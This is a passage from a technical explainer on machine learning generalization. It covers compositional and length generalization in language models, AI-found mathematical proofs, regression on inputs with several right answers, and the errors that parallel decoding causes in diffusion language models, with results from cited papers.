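Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. Each task applied a list of operations to a sequence of symbols. The five operations were reversing the sequence, rotating it, substituting symbols, duplicating them and removing duplicates. The training sets contained about 5,000 steps in total, whether as single steps or as parts of longer tasks. The table shows the share of correct final answers on new tasks:

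| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, written out | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| Three-step tasks, written out | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Three- and five-step tasks, written out | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Three-step tasks, answer only | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

Accumulated error explains only part of the decline. A model that gets three steps right 92% of the time should get nine right about 78% of the time, since $0.92^3$ is roughly 0.78. The model trained on single steps scored 22%, so its individual steps must be less accurate in longer tasks. One likely reason is that each written step repeats the list of remaining operations, and a list of eight is unfamiliar to a model trained on single steps.

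Models that wrote out their steps also did well on new combinations of operations. The researchers left one operation out of all multi-step training tasks but kept it in the single-step examples. With written steps, accuracy on nine-step tasks was still between 67% and 87%, depending on which operation was left out. For reversal it was 87%, compared with 6% for a model that gave only the answer.

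Each step also has to contain everything the next one needs. When the researchers removed the current sequence and the list of remaining operations from the start of each written step, average accuracy fell from 85% to 68% on seven-step tasks but hardly changed on three-step tasks.

Liang and colleagues also proved that the expected loss on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of the expected losses on the individual steps. The constant depends on the number of tokens in each step, not on the number of steps, but the sum still grows as steps are added. This bound holds if the steps in the new task come from the same distributions as the training steps. Otherwise, it needs an extra term for the mismatch at each step, so the guarantee is weak for a new kind of step.

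### A separate context for each subproblem

Writing out steps also creates a long text in which the model can pick up misleading patterns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why training can favour such patterns. Suppose a model must recognise texts made up of zeros followed by the same number of ones. If the training texts have at most four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. Memorising them can be simpler than counting and fits the training data perfectly, but it fails on 000111.

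A recursive model limits the network's input by solving each subproblem in a new context that contains only that subproblem. It then passes back only the answer. To compute add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit, it doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 16, keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7. The context for squaring contains only the 4, not the doubling that produced it.

Yang, Li and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on such expressions. One version saw the complete working, and the other saw only the current subproblem. On computations no longer than those in training, at most 595 tokens, both were almost always right. On longer ones, they differed sharply:

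| Length compared with the training limit | Complete working visible | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Since there are ten possible last digits, an accuracy of 10% is about what guessing would give.

To find out what the first version had learned, the researchers added misleading patterns to the training data. In one training set, a number that appeared deep in the working always equalled the final answer. When the researchers broke this link in the test, the first version, which saw everything, still gave that number 93% of the time and was right 7% of the time. The recursive model, which could not see the number when it gave the final answer, was right 87% of the time.

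The recursive model became less accurate in the longest computations because some subproblems were longer than any in training. Yang, Li and colleagues prove their guarantee only for subproblems that the model has already encountered. The method also needs a task that divides into parts that can be solved separately, which may not be possible when summarising a novel, because the summary may depend on details from chapters that seemed unrelated.

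Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab tried the same idea on larger models and more realistic tasks. Their program stores a long text outside the model's context and lets the model write code that sends pieces of the text to fresh copies of the model. After training on short tasks, this system did well on versions 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model without the program improved less.

The gains were small on eight other sets of long tasks that were not simply longer versions of the training tasks. With a 30-billion-parameter model, training raised the system's average score from 15.3 to 22.3, but the untrained model without the program scored 22.6. With a stronger model, the average rose from 46.1 to 48.5. It reached 58.5 when the researchers trained the system on artificial tasks designed to require the same strategies as the test tasks. That result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems,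 because the designers knew which kinds of task would come up.

In another experiment, a trained model had to solve four tasks in a row, and only a correct answer unlocked the next task. The model had solved these tasks 97.5% of the time individually, so it would have completed about 90% of the chains if the tasks were independent. It completed only 55%. The 97.5% is probably a little high, because the researchers chose tasks that the model had solved well, but this can hardly explain a gap of 35 points. When the researchers trained the model to hand over the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the whole system after each answer, it completed 77.5%. Suggesting the handover in the prompt, without training the model to do it, lowered the completion rate to 47%.

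### Reinforcement learning on composed tasks

In reinforcement learning, the model tries to solve a task, and training makes successful outputs more likely. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training on single operations with training on sequences of operations. In a typical sequence, the model starts with the list 1, 2, 3 and must insert a 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert a 5 at position 1. With positions counted from zero, the answer is 2, 5, 4, 3.

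The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths up to 30. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The same pattern appeared in two other models when sequences mixed insertions with deletions, and in a small test where the model had to call several software functions for one request.

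Mathematically, failures on longer problems can be explained by errors that accumulate and by training data that cover some situations poorly. If the model makes a mistake on a share $\varepsilon$ of single operations, it fails on a sequence of $T$ operations with probability at most $C\varepsilon$, where $C$ is at least $T$. For ten operations and an error rate of 0.1%, this upper bound is at least 1%. $C$ is larger if sequences lead to situations that are rare in the single-operation training data. If some situation is ten times rarer there than in the sequences, the bound rises to at least 10%.

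Liang et al. got better results from single-step training, and their model scored 92% on three-step tasks. This is probably because they trained it to write each step in a fixed format with all the necessary information, so that a step in a long task looked much like a training example. He et al., by contrast, rewarded only the final answer. Even in Liang et al.'s experiments, adding short multi-step tasks to the training helped a great deal.

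Training on composed tasks was less successful when the model had to combine results from different branches of a computation. In these cases, accuracy fell sharply as problems grew. Gains were modest on tasks that required new skills, such as working with points in several dimensions instead of single numbers.

### Do language models only interpolate?

People often conclude from such failures that language models only interpolate, but this strong claim is hard to defend literally because new inputs with many features nearly always fall outside the convex hull of the training data. If it means that models succeed only on problems similar enough to their training data, the claim is uninformative until someone defines "similar enough" without looking at whether the model succeeded. A testable version is that models can only repeat or blend answers already in their training text.

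Mathematical results from 2026 are strong evidence against that version. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the construction used ideas from a distant area of mathematics, and human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks.

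The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that OpenAI's models had solved ten more open problems by early August. One was whether the chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. Yuen (2026) recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* spending a couple of years on that problem as a graduate student. Another was about lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in many dimensions. The model proved that it is hard for computers to find the grid point nearest to a given location, even if the answer is allowed to be much farther away than the nearest point. The models can't have copied any of these solutions, because nobody had solved the problems before.

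The published successes don't show how often such attempts work. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success.

The proof of a new theorem can still consist of familiar steps. If a mathematician knows 1,000 useful moves and a proof takes 20 of them, there are $10^{60}$ possible sequences, and people have written down hardly any of them. A model that has learned which moves tend to be useful in which situations can search these sequences far more efficiently than by picking moves at random. Most sequences will still fail, so the search also needs a way to recognise a correct proof. A proof checker such as Lean can do this for proofs written in its formal language, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the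 rules. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, a specialist in computer-aided mathematics, describes this combination as the insights of machine learning together with the precision of mathematics.

Checking can make an unreliable model useful. If a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000, then 5,000 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of including a correct one, which a perfect checker would identify. Checking each step also helps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. With a second try whenever a checker finds a mistake, the success rate rises to 99.99% for each step and 99% for all 100. Both calculations assume that failing once doesn't make the model more likely to fail again. In practice, a model's attempts are often similar, partly because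 training can narrow the range of its answers.

The 2026 results show that a language model, given enough attempts and some way to tell good ones from bad, can reach correct conclusions that were not in its training data. They don't show whether any single step was new, because it isn't possible to tell from a finished proof which steps were in the training data. They also don't show that a model's first answer to an unfamiliar problem is likely to be right. This matters when someone asks a model to forecast next year's sales, because they get one prediction and can't check it until the year is over.

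## Checking whether an input has more than one right answer

A model can fail even with plenty of examples and familiar inputs if the task has several right answers for the same input. It usually outputs a compromise between them, which may be wrong.

### Why squared loss leads to the average

Suppose an input occurs with several different outputs $y$, and let $m$ be their average, the conditional mean. For any prediction $c$, the error $y-c$ is the sum of $y-m$ and $m-c$. Squaring this sum and averaging over the outputs gives an expected loss of

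$$E[(y-c)^2]=E[(y-m)^2]+2(m-c)\,E[y-m]+(m-c)^2.$$

The middle term is zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term is the spread of the outputs, which doesn't depend on the prediction. The last term is smallest when $c=m$, so the conditional mean is the best prediction, even if that output never occurs.

A robot arm with two links can put its hand at the same point using different joint angles. In this example, each link has length 1 and the arm starts at (0, 0). The first angle gives the direction of the first link, and the second gives how far the second link turns from that direction. Angles of (0°, 90°) put the elbow at (1, 0) and the hand at (1, 1). Angles of (90°, −90°) put the elbow at (0, 1) and the hand again at (1, 1).

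If a model learns to predict the angles from the position of the hand, and both solutions are equally common in the training data, predicting their average minimises squared loss. For a hand at (1, 1), the average is (45°, 0°), which straightens the arm and puts the hand at (1.41, 1.41), 0.59 too far out. The same happens for other targets because the two solutions are mirror images, so their average is always a straight arm that points in the right direction but reaches too far.

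Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, gave an early full account of this problem for neural networks. Bishop showed that training on unlimited data produces a network that outputs the conditional mean, then trained networks to control an arm with links of 0.8 and 0.2, using 1,000 random arm positions. Networks with 5 to 30 hidden units performed about equally well, and the best had a typical error of 0.058. The errors were largest where the arm could reach the target with its elbow bent either way. There the network nearly straightened the arm, as expected from averaging the two solutions. A network that predicted a probability distribution with two peaks had a typical error of 0.005.

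### Other models, other losses and more data

Random forests average in the same way. If a leaf contains equal numbers of both solutions, it predicts a straight arm. A tree with one training example in each leaf does return a real solution, but the forest averages hundreds of such trees, with about half predicting each elbow direction.

Absolute loss doesn't solve the problem either. In the restaurant example, any suggestion between one o'clock and eight has an average error of 3.5 hours, so under absolute loss half past four is as good as one o'clock. If 60% of the bookings are for lunch, the median is a lunchtime, but it is later than five-sixths of the lunch bookings.

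More data only makes the estimate of the average of the right outputs more precise. In *Resolving Multi-Modal Regression by Difference-Quotient-Based Clustering*, Huang (2026) created artificial data in which each input had five right outputs, one from each of five rules. A plain network's average squared distance from the nearest right output was about 1.3 to 1.4 with either 400 or 2,500 training examples. When the network also received a code for the rule behind each example, the distance fell from about 0.21 to 0.09 as the data grew.

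A learning curve can be misleading when inputs have more than one right answer. If training and test errors are both high and close together, the model may be averaging over those answers rather than being too simple.

### When several answers do no harm

A classifier that picks a single category can usually cope with several right answers. Suppose people label similar holiday photographs "beach" half the time and "sea" half the time. The training target is 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the others, so the conditional mean is the probability of each label. Bishop shows that squared loss and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, both train the classifier towards this mean. The classifier therefore gives each label 50%, and either choice is right.

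When an input has several right answers, a classifier's probabilities need a different interpretation, because a label with a probability of 50% may be right every time. The most likely label can also be wrong if there are many right ones. If eight right labels get 10% each and a common mistake gets 20%, the classifier will pick the mistake. If the output consists of several categories, such as the words of a sentence, picking the most likely value for each one can mix different answers.

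Averaging numbers is also harmless if every value between two right answers is right. If any room temperature from 19 to 22 degrees is comfortable, so is the average of several comfortable temperatures. Ghahramani (1994), in *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation*, says averaging causes harm when the set of right answers is not convex, meaning that some point between two right answers is wrong. Ghahramani credits Jordan and Rumelhart with pointing out in 1992 that this limits the accuracy of least squares.

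### Labels that switch between right answers

Training data often contain only one answer per input, even when others would be just as good. The labels can still switch between very different answers when the input changes slightly.

In *Learning Hard Optimization Problems*, Kotary, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2021) took a factory scheduling problem with 20 jobs and 20 machines and made 5,000 versions of it by slowing down one machine by different amounts. When a solver handled each version separately, similar versions often got very different schedules. They then made a second set of labels by working through the versions in order and choosing, among equally good schedules, one close to the previous version's.

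A network trained on the first set predicted start times with an error of 194% of the average task length. With the second set, the error was 23%. Schedule length gives a slightly fairer comparison, because each network's error is measured against its own labels and the second set is easier to match. After a repair step removed conflicts, the first network's schedules were 10.3% longer than the target schedules, and the second's were 4.0% longer. In a power network with interchangeable generators, consistent labels reduced the excess cost from 3.8% to 0.36%.

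Jore and Liu (2026) proved in *Bifurcation Models* how irregular such labels can be. Suppose the right answers for an input $x$ are $f_1(x),\dots,f_n(x)$, and each function changes at a limited rate around every input. Let $M$ be the set of inputs with at least two different right answers, and let $|M|$ be its size (a length, area or volume). Then for every $a$ from 0 to $|M|$, there is a rule that always picks a right answer but is discontinuous on a set of inputs of size exactly $a$.

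For example, suppose each $x$ between 0 and 1 has two right answers, $x+1$ and $x-1$, and we label $x$ with $x+1$ if it is rational and $x-1$ otherwise. Every label is right, but every interval, however short, contains both rational and irrational numbers, so the target jumps by 2 at every point. If we use this rule only up to 0.3 and label the rest with $x-1$, the target is discontinuous only between 0 and 0.3, on a set of size 0.3.

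No real solver labels inputs this way, so the theorem describes a worst case. It shows that checking that every label is correct doesn't guarantee that a model can learn the labels.

### A model that reaches different answers from different starts

Jore and Liu's alternative is a network that repeatedly improves a provisional answer. It starts from some $y_0$ and computes

$$y_{t+1}=g(y_t,x),$$

with the same weights at every step. To train it on inputs with known answers, they draw random starting points, find the right answer nearest to each one, and train the network to end there.

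In the example above, the right answers for $x=0.5$ are 1.5 and −0.5. A start above 0.5 should lead to 1.5, and one below 0.5 to −0.5. If the start is always 0 and $x$ can also be negative, the final answer is $x+1$ for negative $x$ and $x-1$ for positive $x$, with a single jump at $x=0$.

The researchers proved that a suitable $g$ exists whenever the answers change at a limited rate around every input. This $g$ also changes at a limited rate as $x$ changes, which should make it easier for a network to learn. Almost every starting point leads to a right answer, and every right answer can be reached from some starting point. For almost every fixed starting point, the final answer can jump only on a set of inputs of size zero. The convergence results exclude inputs where separate answers meet, and the proof doesn't show that training will find such a $g$.

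Jore and Liu tested the idea on two toy tasks. In the first, the right answers were $1/|x|$ and $-1/|x|$. For comparison, they trained a model on single labels that switched between the two answers from one interval to the next. Its test error was 0.18 with 4 intervals and 10.6 with 64, compared with 0.0028 for the model with random starts. In the second task, based on an equation with two stable solutions, the errors were 0.58 with 64 intervals and 0.0002 with random starts.

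The networks trained on 64 intervals probably predicted the average of the two answers. In the first task that average is zero, and always predicting zero would give a mean squared error of about 10.9 if the test inputs were spread like the training inputs. In the second task, predicting the midpoint would give an error of about 0.59. Both figures are very close to the reported errors, so rapidly switching labels seem to have had the same effect as random ones. But the model with random starts had an advantage, because its training data listed both answers for every input.

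Two larger experiments needed no list of answers. In one, every node of a triangular grid has a spin of +1 or −1, and the energy is lower when neighbours have opposite spins. The three spins in a triangle can't all differ from one another, so many arrangements are about equally good. Jore and Liu trained some networks to copy one arrangement per grid from a solver, and others to lower the energy. On new grids, the copying networks reached average energies of −0.06 and −0.09 per node. Of the networks trained to lower the energy, a plain one reached −0.75 and one with repeated steps reached −0.98. The network with repeated steps also found about 14 different arrangements from 20 starts.

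The plain network gave only one answer per grid, so much of the improvement did not require producing several answers. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to switching labels, because these networks trained directly on the quantity the test measured.

Different starts don't always lead to different answers. The other experiment used the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a material separates into two phases. Training on energy alone led to nearly the same state from every start. Rewarding differences between the final states raised the average to 16 distinct states per 20 starts, but the error in solving the equation rose about sixfold.

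Choosing labels by a fixed rule can help without fully solving the problem. In *Proximal Targets*, Daimi (2026) trained a small network to solve Sudoku puzzles with 2 to 64 solutions each. The network improved a draft answer over eight passes. With one arbitrary solution per puzzle as the label, it solved 2.5% of new puzzles, and a network four times as large solved 2.4%. When the label was always the first solution that a particular solver finds, the original network solved 51.3%. When each pass was trained towards the solution nearest to its current draft, the network solved 98.8%. Daimi also proved that if nothing in a puzzle indicates which solution the data contain, no network can reduce the expected loss below a certain level.

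### Does the task run a process backwards?

An analyst can often tell before looking at any data that some inputs will have more than one right answer. If different causes can have the same effect, predicting the cause from that effect has several right answers. Bishop fitted networks to 1,000 points from a curve that gives one $x$ for every $t$. Predicting $x$ from $t$ worked very well, but predicting $t$ from $x$ with the same points worked very badly, because some values of $x$ correspond to three values of $t$.

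Ghahramani gives three reasons why such tasks can have several answers:

- **Spare freedom.** An arm with three joints can reach most points on a flat surface in infinitely many ways.
- **Symmetry.** In a simple model of the vocal tract, different tongue positions can produce the same vowel. Averaging them gave sounds that were off by 170 hertz, compared with 16 hertz when the model chose one solution.
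- **Missing information.** If two objects in a room affect the sensors but each training label gives the location of only one, regression predicts a single object somewhere between them.

A simple way to look for symmetry is to change a right answer and check whether the result is also right. Swapping two equally qualified nurses in a rota gives another good rota, so the task has at least two right answers.

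### Looking for several answers in the data

The most direct evidence is a pair of nearly identical inputs with very different labels. Huang measures this as

$$r=\frac{\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert},$$

the distance between two outputs divided by the distance between their inputs. A large ratio is only a reason to look closer. Ordinary noise also makes it large when the inputs are almost the same, because the denominator is then close to zero.

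Plotting the label differences for many pairs of close inputs is more informative. When the hand is near (1, 1), the arm's second angle differs within a pair by either about 0° or about 180°. If the labels differed only because of ordinary noise, the differences would form a single hump around zero.

Searching only for identical inputs can miss cases where an input has several right answers. Brouwer (2002), in *Storing Many-to-many mappings on a Feed-forward Neural Network Using Fuzzy Sets*, warns that small errors in the inputs can make such data look as if each input had only one output. Brouwer's example is predicting children's ages from their parents' ages and the length of the marriage, where one couple has children aged 1.5, 2.8 and 8.7.

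The comparison should also cover different parts of the input range. *IMLE Policy* (2025) reports that in robot demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block, people pushed left and right equally often at the centre of the top edge, but towards either end, most pushed to the nearer side. An average over all positions would understate the problem at the centre.

If close pairs are rare, the analyst can collect repeated labels by giving the same input to several people, or to a solver with different starting points. Rerunning a solver with identical settings will often return the same answer. If two answers are equally common, five independent labels will all agree only 6% of the time. If an answer has a share of 10%, it will be absent from five labels 59% of the time, and a 90% chance of seeing it requires 22 labels. Collecting a few labels for each of many inputs is therefore better than relying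 on one input.

A fitted model's residuals (actual outputs minus predictions) can also reveal two answers. If a restaurant's model predicts 4:30 pm when the two answers are 1 pm and 8 pm, the residuals cluster around −3.5 and +3.5 hours, with almost none near zero. The analyst should plot residuals from held-out data in groups of similar inputs. For the robot arm, the distance between the two answers depends on the target, so plotting all the residuals together would blur the peaks. Two equally common answers with Gaussian scatter show separate peaks only if they are more than two standard deviations apart.

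### Telling several right answers from noise and missing inputs

Two peaks can appear even when each input has only one right answer, because some labels are mistakes, such as prices with a missing zero, or because the data lacks a column that determines the answer. To check, the analyst can take pairs of nearly identical inputs with different labels and ask someone who knows the task whether both labels are right and whether a missing column would explain the difference.

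One test is whether the average of the two labels would be a good answer. If two thermometers in the same room show 19.8 and 20.2 degrees, the average is probably closer to the truth than either reading. The difference between them is then noise, and squared loss is suitable. For the robot arm, the average is worse than either label.

If the average is bad, the expert should also judge whether both labels would still be right if they were swapped. The arm's labels would be, so that task has several right answers. In the restaurant example, a swap would offer dinner to a guest who wants lunch. Each label is right only for its own guest, so the data lack an input, the guest's choice of lunch or dinner. If a label was already wrong before the swap, it is a labelling error.

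Whether an input has more than one right answer can depend on what the model is for. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes a driving model that could produce conflicting left and right decisions in a city when it had no route to follow. Both turns may be right if the car only has to drive safely, but if a passenger wants to reach the station, the input is missing the destination.

Sometimes which right answer appears in the data depends on a variable missing from the inputs, even though the user has no preference. In *DeepOPF-AL*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied power grids in which the same electricity demand can lead to several solutions. The solver that produced the training data gave different results depending on its starting point, so they added the starting point to the neural network's inputs, which left each input with a single answer. The network's solutions were noticeably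 better than those of an earlier method with a network of the same size.

Even when a task is known for having several right answers, its dataset may contain few inputs with more than one. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) introduces a test for such inputs in robot demonstrations and finds only limited signs of them in standard simulated benchmarks. Plain regression remained competitive on those benchmarks, so an analyst should measure how often such inputs occur before switching to a more complicated model.

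## Outputs whose parts must fit together

A relational output is right only if its parts fit one another. A factory schedule must not put two jobs on the same machine at once, a ranking must give each place to a different candidate, and a completed Sudoku grid must not repeat a digit in any row, column or box. Many models nevertheless use factorised prediction, which treats the parts as independent given the input and predicts each one separately. This is fast because a network can output all the parts in one pass. It also works in principle when only one output is right, since the input then determines every part. When several outputs are right, a factorised model can mix parts of one with parts of another.

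### Two digits and ten switches

Suppose 01 and 10 are both right for the same input and equally common in the training data. Each digit is 0 half the time, so a perfect factorised model gives 0 and 1 a probability of 50% each in both positions. If a program then draws each digit at random, it returns 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often and is wrong half the time.

Picking the likeliest value of each part can be even worse than drawing at random. Suppose exactly one of ten switches must be on, and it can be any of them. Each switch is on with a probability of 10%, so independent draws turn on exactly one with probability

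$$10\times 0.1\times 0.9^9\approx 0.39.$$

Suppose exactly one of ten switches should be on, and each is equally likely to be the one. A program that turns each switch on independently with a 10% chance leaves them all off 35% of the time and turns on two or more 26% of the time. A program that always picks the most likely state for each switch leaves all ten off, so it is never right. It still sets nine of the ten switches correctly, so it would score 90% on a measure that counts correct parts.

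When a model draws each candidate's place in a ranking independently, longer rankings are less likely to be valid. If $n$ candidates are equally good, the probability that they all get different places is $n!/n^n$, which is 22% for three candidates, 4% for five and 0.04% for ten.

### Total correlation

To measure this problem, let the loss be the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the output in the data. This loss is in bits. A model that predicts the two digits as a pair can give 01 and 10 a probability of one half each, for a loss of 1 bit. The best factorised model gives each pair a probability of one quarter, for a loss of 2 bits. The difference, 1 bit, is the total correlation of the two digits. For an output $Y$ with parts $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ and an input $x$, the general formula is

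$$C(Y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(Y_i\mid x)-H(Y\mid x),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the lowest average loss that any prediction of that quantity can reach. For the digits, this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Fei Huang and others that the loss of a factorised model always exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least the total correlation. A larger network or more data can't remove this excess, because it remains even when the model predicts every part perfectly.

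The total correlation $C$ is 1.37 bits for the ten switches and stays below 1.45 bits however many switches there are. For the order of ten candidates, it is 11.4 bits and grows without limit as candidates are added. A program that draws each part from its exact probabilities gets a right output with probability at least $2^{-C}$. In these examples the probability is exactly $2^{-C}$, which gives the 50%, 39% and 0.04% above.

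A task can have several right outputs without this loss. If 00, 01, 10 and 11 are all right and equally common, the total correlation is zero, and drawing each digit independently always gives a right output.

A model can also predict the output in several steps, using the earlier parts as input to the later ones. Kang and colleagues prove that the unavoidable loss is then the sum of the average total correlations among the parts predicted together at each step. This loss is zero if the model predicts one part at a time, but even small groups can cause many errors. A program that fills a ranking of ten candidates two places at a time, without reusing anyone already placed, gets a valid ranking only 25% of the time, because it can give both places to the same candidate.

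### Language models that fill in many tokens at once

Most language models produce one token per pass through the network. A masked diffusion model can produce several. Its developers train it by hiding random tokens in a text and having it predict them. To generate an answer, it works as follows:

1. A program places a row of blank positions after the user's prompt.
2. The network reads the whole text and outputs a probability for every possible token at every blank position.
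3. The program fills in some of the blanks, usually those with the most confident predictions.
4. The network reads the text again with these tokens in place, and the process repeats until no blanks are left.

When a diffusion language model fills in several tokens at the same step, it predicts each one independently of the others, so they may not fit together. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", followed by two blanks. When the model predicted both words at once, the most likely combination was "Harry Wars".

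This result occurs only when the model's probabilities are slightly inaccurate. If they were exact, "Harry" would be as probable as "Potter", and the most probable combination would be a real title or tied with one. If the model instead gives "Harry" and "Wars" 55% each, "Harry Wars" gets about 30% and each real title gets about 25%. Drawing words at random can mix the titles even when the probabilities are exact.

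When a task has more than two right answers, choosing the most likely token at each position can produce a wrong answer, even if the probabilities for each position are exact. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-Based Refinement for Parallel Masked Diffusion Language Models*, imagine training data with three sums: 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 3 = 5 and 3 + 2 = 5. If the sums are equally common, the most likely first number is 2, the most likely second number is 2 and the most likely result is 5, each with a probability of two thirds. Combining these choices gives 2 + 2 = 5.

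### ParallelBench

Kang and colleagues built ParallelBench to measure how much accuracy such models lose when they fill in more tokens per step. It has 17 tasks that are mostly easy for people. In ten, the model works with a queue of customers, for example by copying, reversing or shuffling the list of names. Five are writing tasks, such as summarising a conversation or making a sentence from four given words. The last two are small puzzles with numbers.

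Two of the queue tasks show the effect of total correlation most clearly. In one, the model must replace the customer at a stated position, so there is one right answer. In the other, it may replace any one customer, which is the switch problem in another form. The researchers tested LLaDA 1.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on queues of three to six people. When it filled in one token at a time, it was almost always right if it could choose the customer, but right less than half the time if the prompt stated the position. As it filled in more tokens per step, its accuracy fell quickly when it could choose the customer and hardly changed when the position was stated. Its accuracy fell fastest on another queue task, shuffling, where it went from nearly perfect to zero.

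The problem persisted after extra training, with 20,000 examples per task. The model was almost always right when it generated one token at a time, and it replaced a customer at a stated position accurately even with many tokens per step. But its accuracy on shuffling and on replacing a random customer still fell as it generated more tokens per step.

Performance on the writing tasks got worse too, most of all when the four given words had little to do with each other. When generating two tokens per step, the model wrote "an disrespectful student", probably because it chose the article independently of the next word. It also swapped two surnames when it shuffled Jack Burns, Jessica Martin and Tyler Lopez into Jessica Lopez, Jack Burns and Tyler Martin.

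The researchers also compared several models on queues of 15 people and on 4 × 4 Latin squares, in which each row and column must contain four symbols once each. LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, another open diffusion model, filled in two tokens per step. Mercury is a commercial diffusion model that sets its own number. The last three models produce one token at a time. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

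| Model | Reverse | Shuffle | Replace anyone | Latin square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 1.5 | 99 | 18 | 70 | 35 |
| Dream | 91 | 87 | 99 | 35 |
| Mercury | 100 | 92 | 98 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65 | 85 | 88 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 96 | 88 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Dream's score on shuffling does not necessarily contradict the theory. Filling in two names per step would give a valid order only about a third of the time if each name were a single token and every order were equally likely. But names consist of several tokens, and a model can favour some orders. For example, reversing the queue counts as a valid shuffle, and if a model always did so, only one name would be possible at each position. Total correlation limits how well a factorised model can reproduce varied answers, so a model that always gives one of them can avoid the loss.

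Producing an output one token at a time doesn't guarantee that its parts will be consistent. Llama works this way and scored 24% on Latin squares. A task can also be hard even if its total correlation is zero. ParallelBench's 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles have zero total correlation because each has only one solution, but Claude 3.5 Haiku solved only 21% of them.

### Choosing which tokens to fill in together

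A common way to limit mistakes is to fill in only the tokens whose probability exceeds a threshold, or the single most probable token if none does. In the switch example, each of the ten switches has a 90% chance of being off. A threshold of 85% turns them all off at once, although exactly one should be on. With a threshold of 95%, the program sets one switch at a time and always ends with exactly one on. But with 100 switches, each has a 99% chance of being off, so the 95% threshold also turns them all off at once.

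*Stability-Weighted Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that separate predictions come close to the true joint distribution when confidence is near 1. How near it must be depends on the number of tokens. If $n$ tokens each have a true probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, the probability that all of them are right is at least $1-n\varepsilon$. This lower bound is 95% for five tokens at 99%, but it falls to zero for ten tokens at 90% and so guarantees nothing.

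A model can also be confident too early. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model solving arithmetic problems was often confident about the end of its text, where the final answer goes, before it had filled in the working. Accuracy rose from 57.0% to 62.3% when the model had to fill in the answer last, and to 72.0% when it also had to fill in the numbers in each calculation before the result. The paper's own method delays a token while the text before it is too uncertain. On two models and four sets of mathematics and programming problems, this method was 2.2 to 6.1 times as fast as the models' default settings and slightly more accurate in every case.

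Other methods try to find out which tokens depend on each other. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, use the model's attention weights as a guide and avoid filling in two positions together if they attend strongly to each other. Oved and Wolf (2026), in *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, measure the dependence directly. They provisionally fill in one token and compute how much the model's confidence in the others changes. To save time, they do this for only the most confident candidates and recompute only the blanks in the current block of text. With LLaDA-8B, this gave the following accuracy and time per answer:

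| Test | One token per step | Oved and Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.9%, 32.4 s | 76.3%, 5.9 s |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 33.8%, 26.2 s | 31.2%, 6.1 s |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 41.5%, 12.3 s | 39.0%, 2.8 s |
| Programming (MBPP) | 30.0%, 26.9 s | 29.0%, 4.0 s |

The losses are much smaller than on ParallelBench's hardest tasks, probably because much of the text in a solution is predictable from what comes before it. In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that the tokens a 100-billion-parameter model filled in together were mostly line breaks, punctuation, mathematical symbols and stock phrases. They also tested eight diffusion models on 58 benchmarks. These were generally less accurate than ordinary models, and those that came closest worked on small blocks of text. One of them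 was most accurate with blocks of four tokens, filled in one at a time, which loses most of the speed advantage.

### Sets and the order of their items

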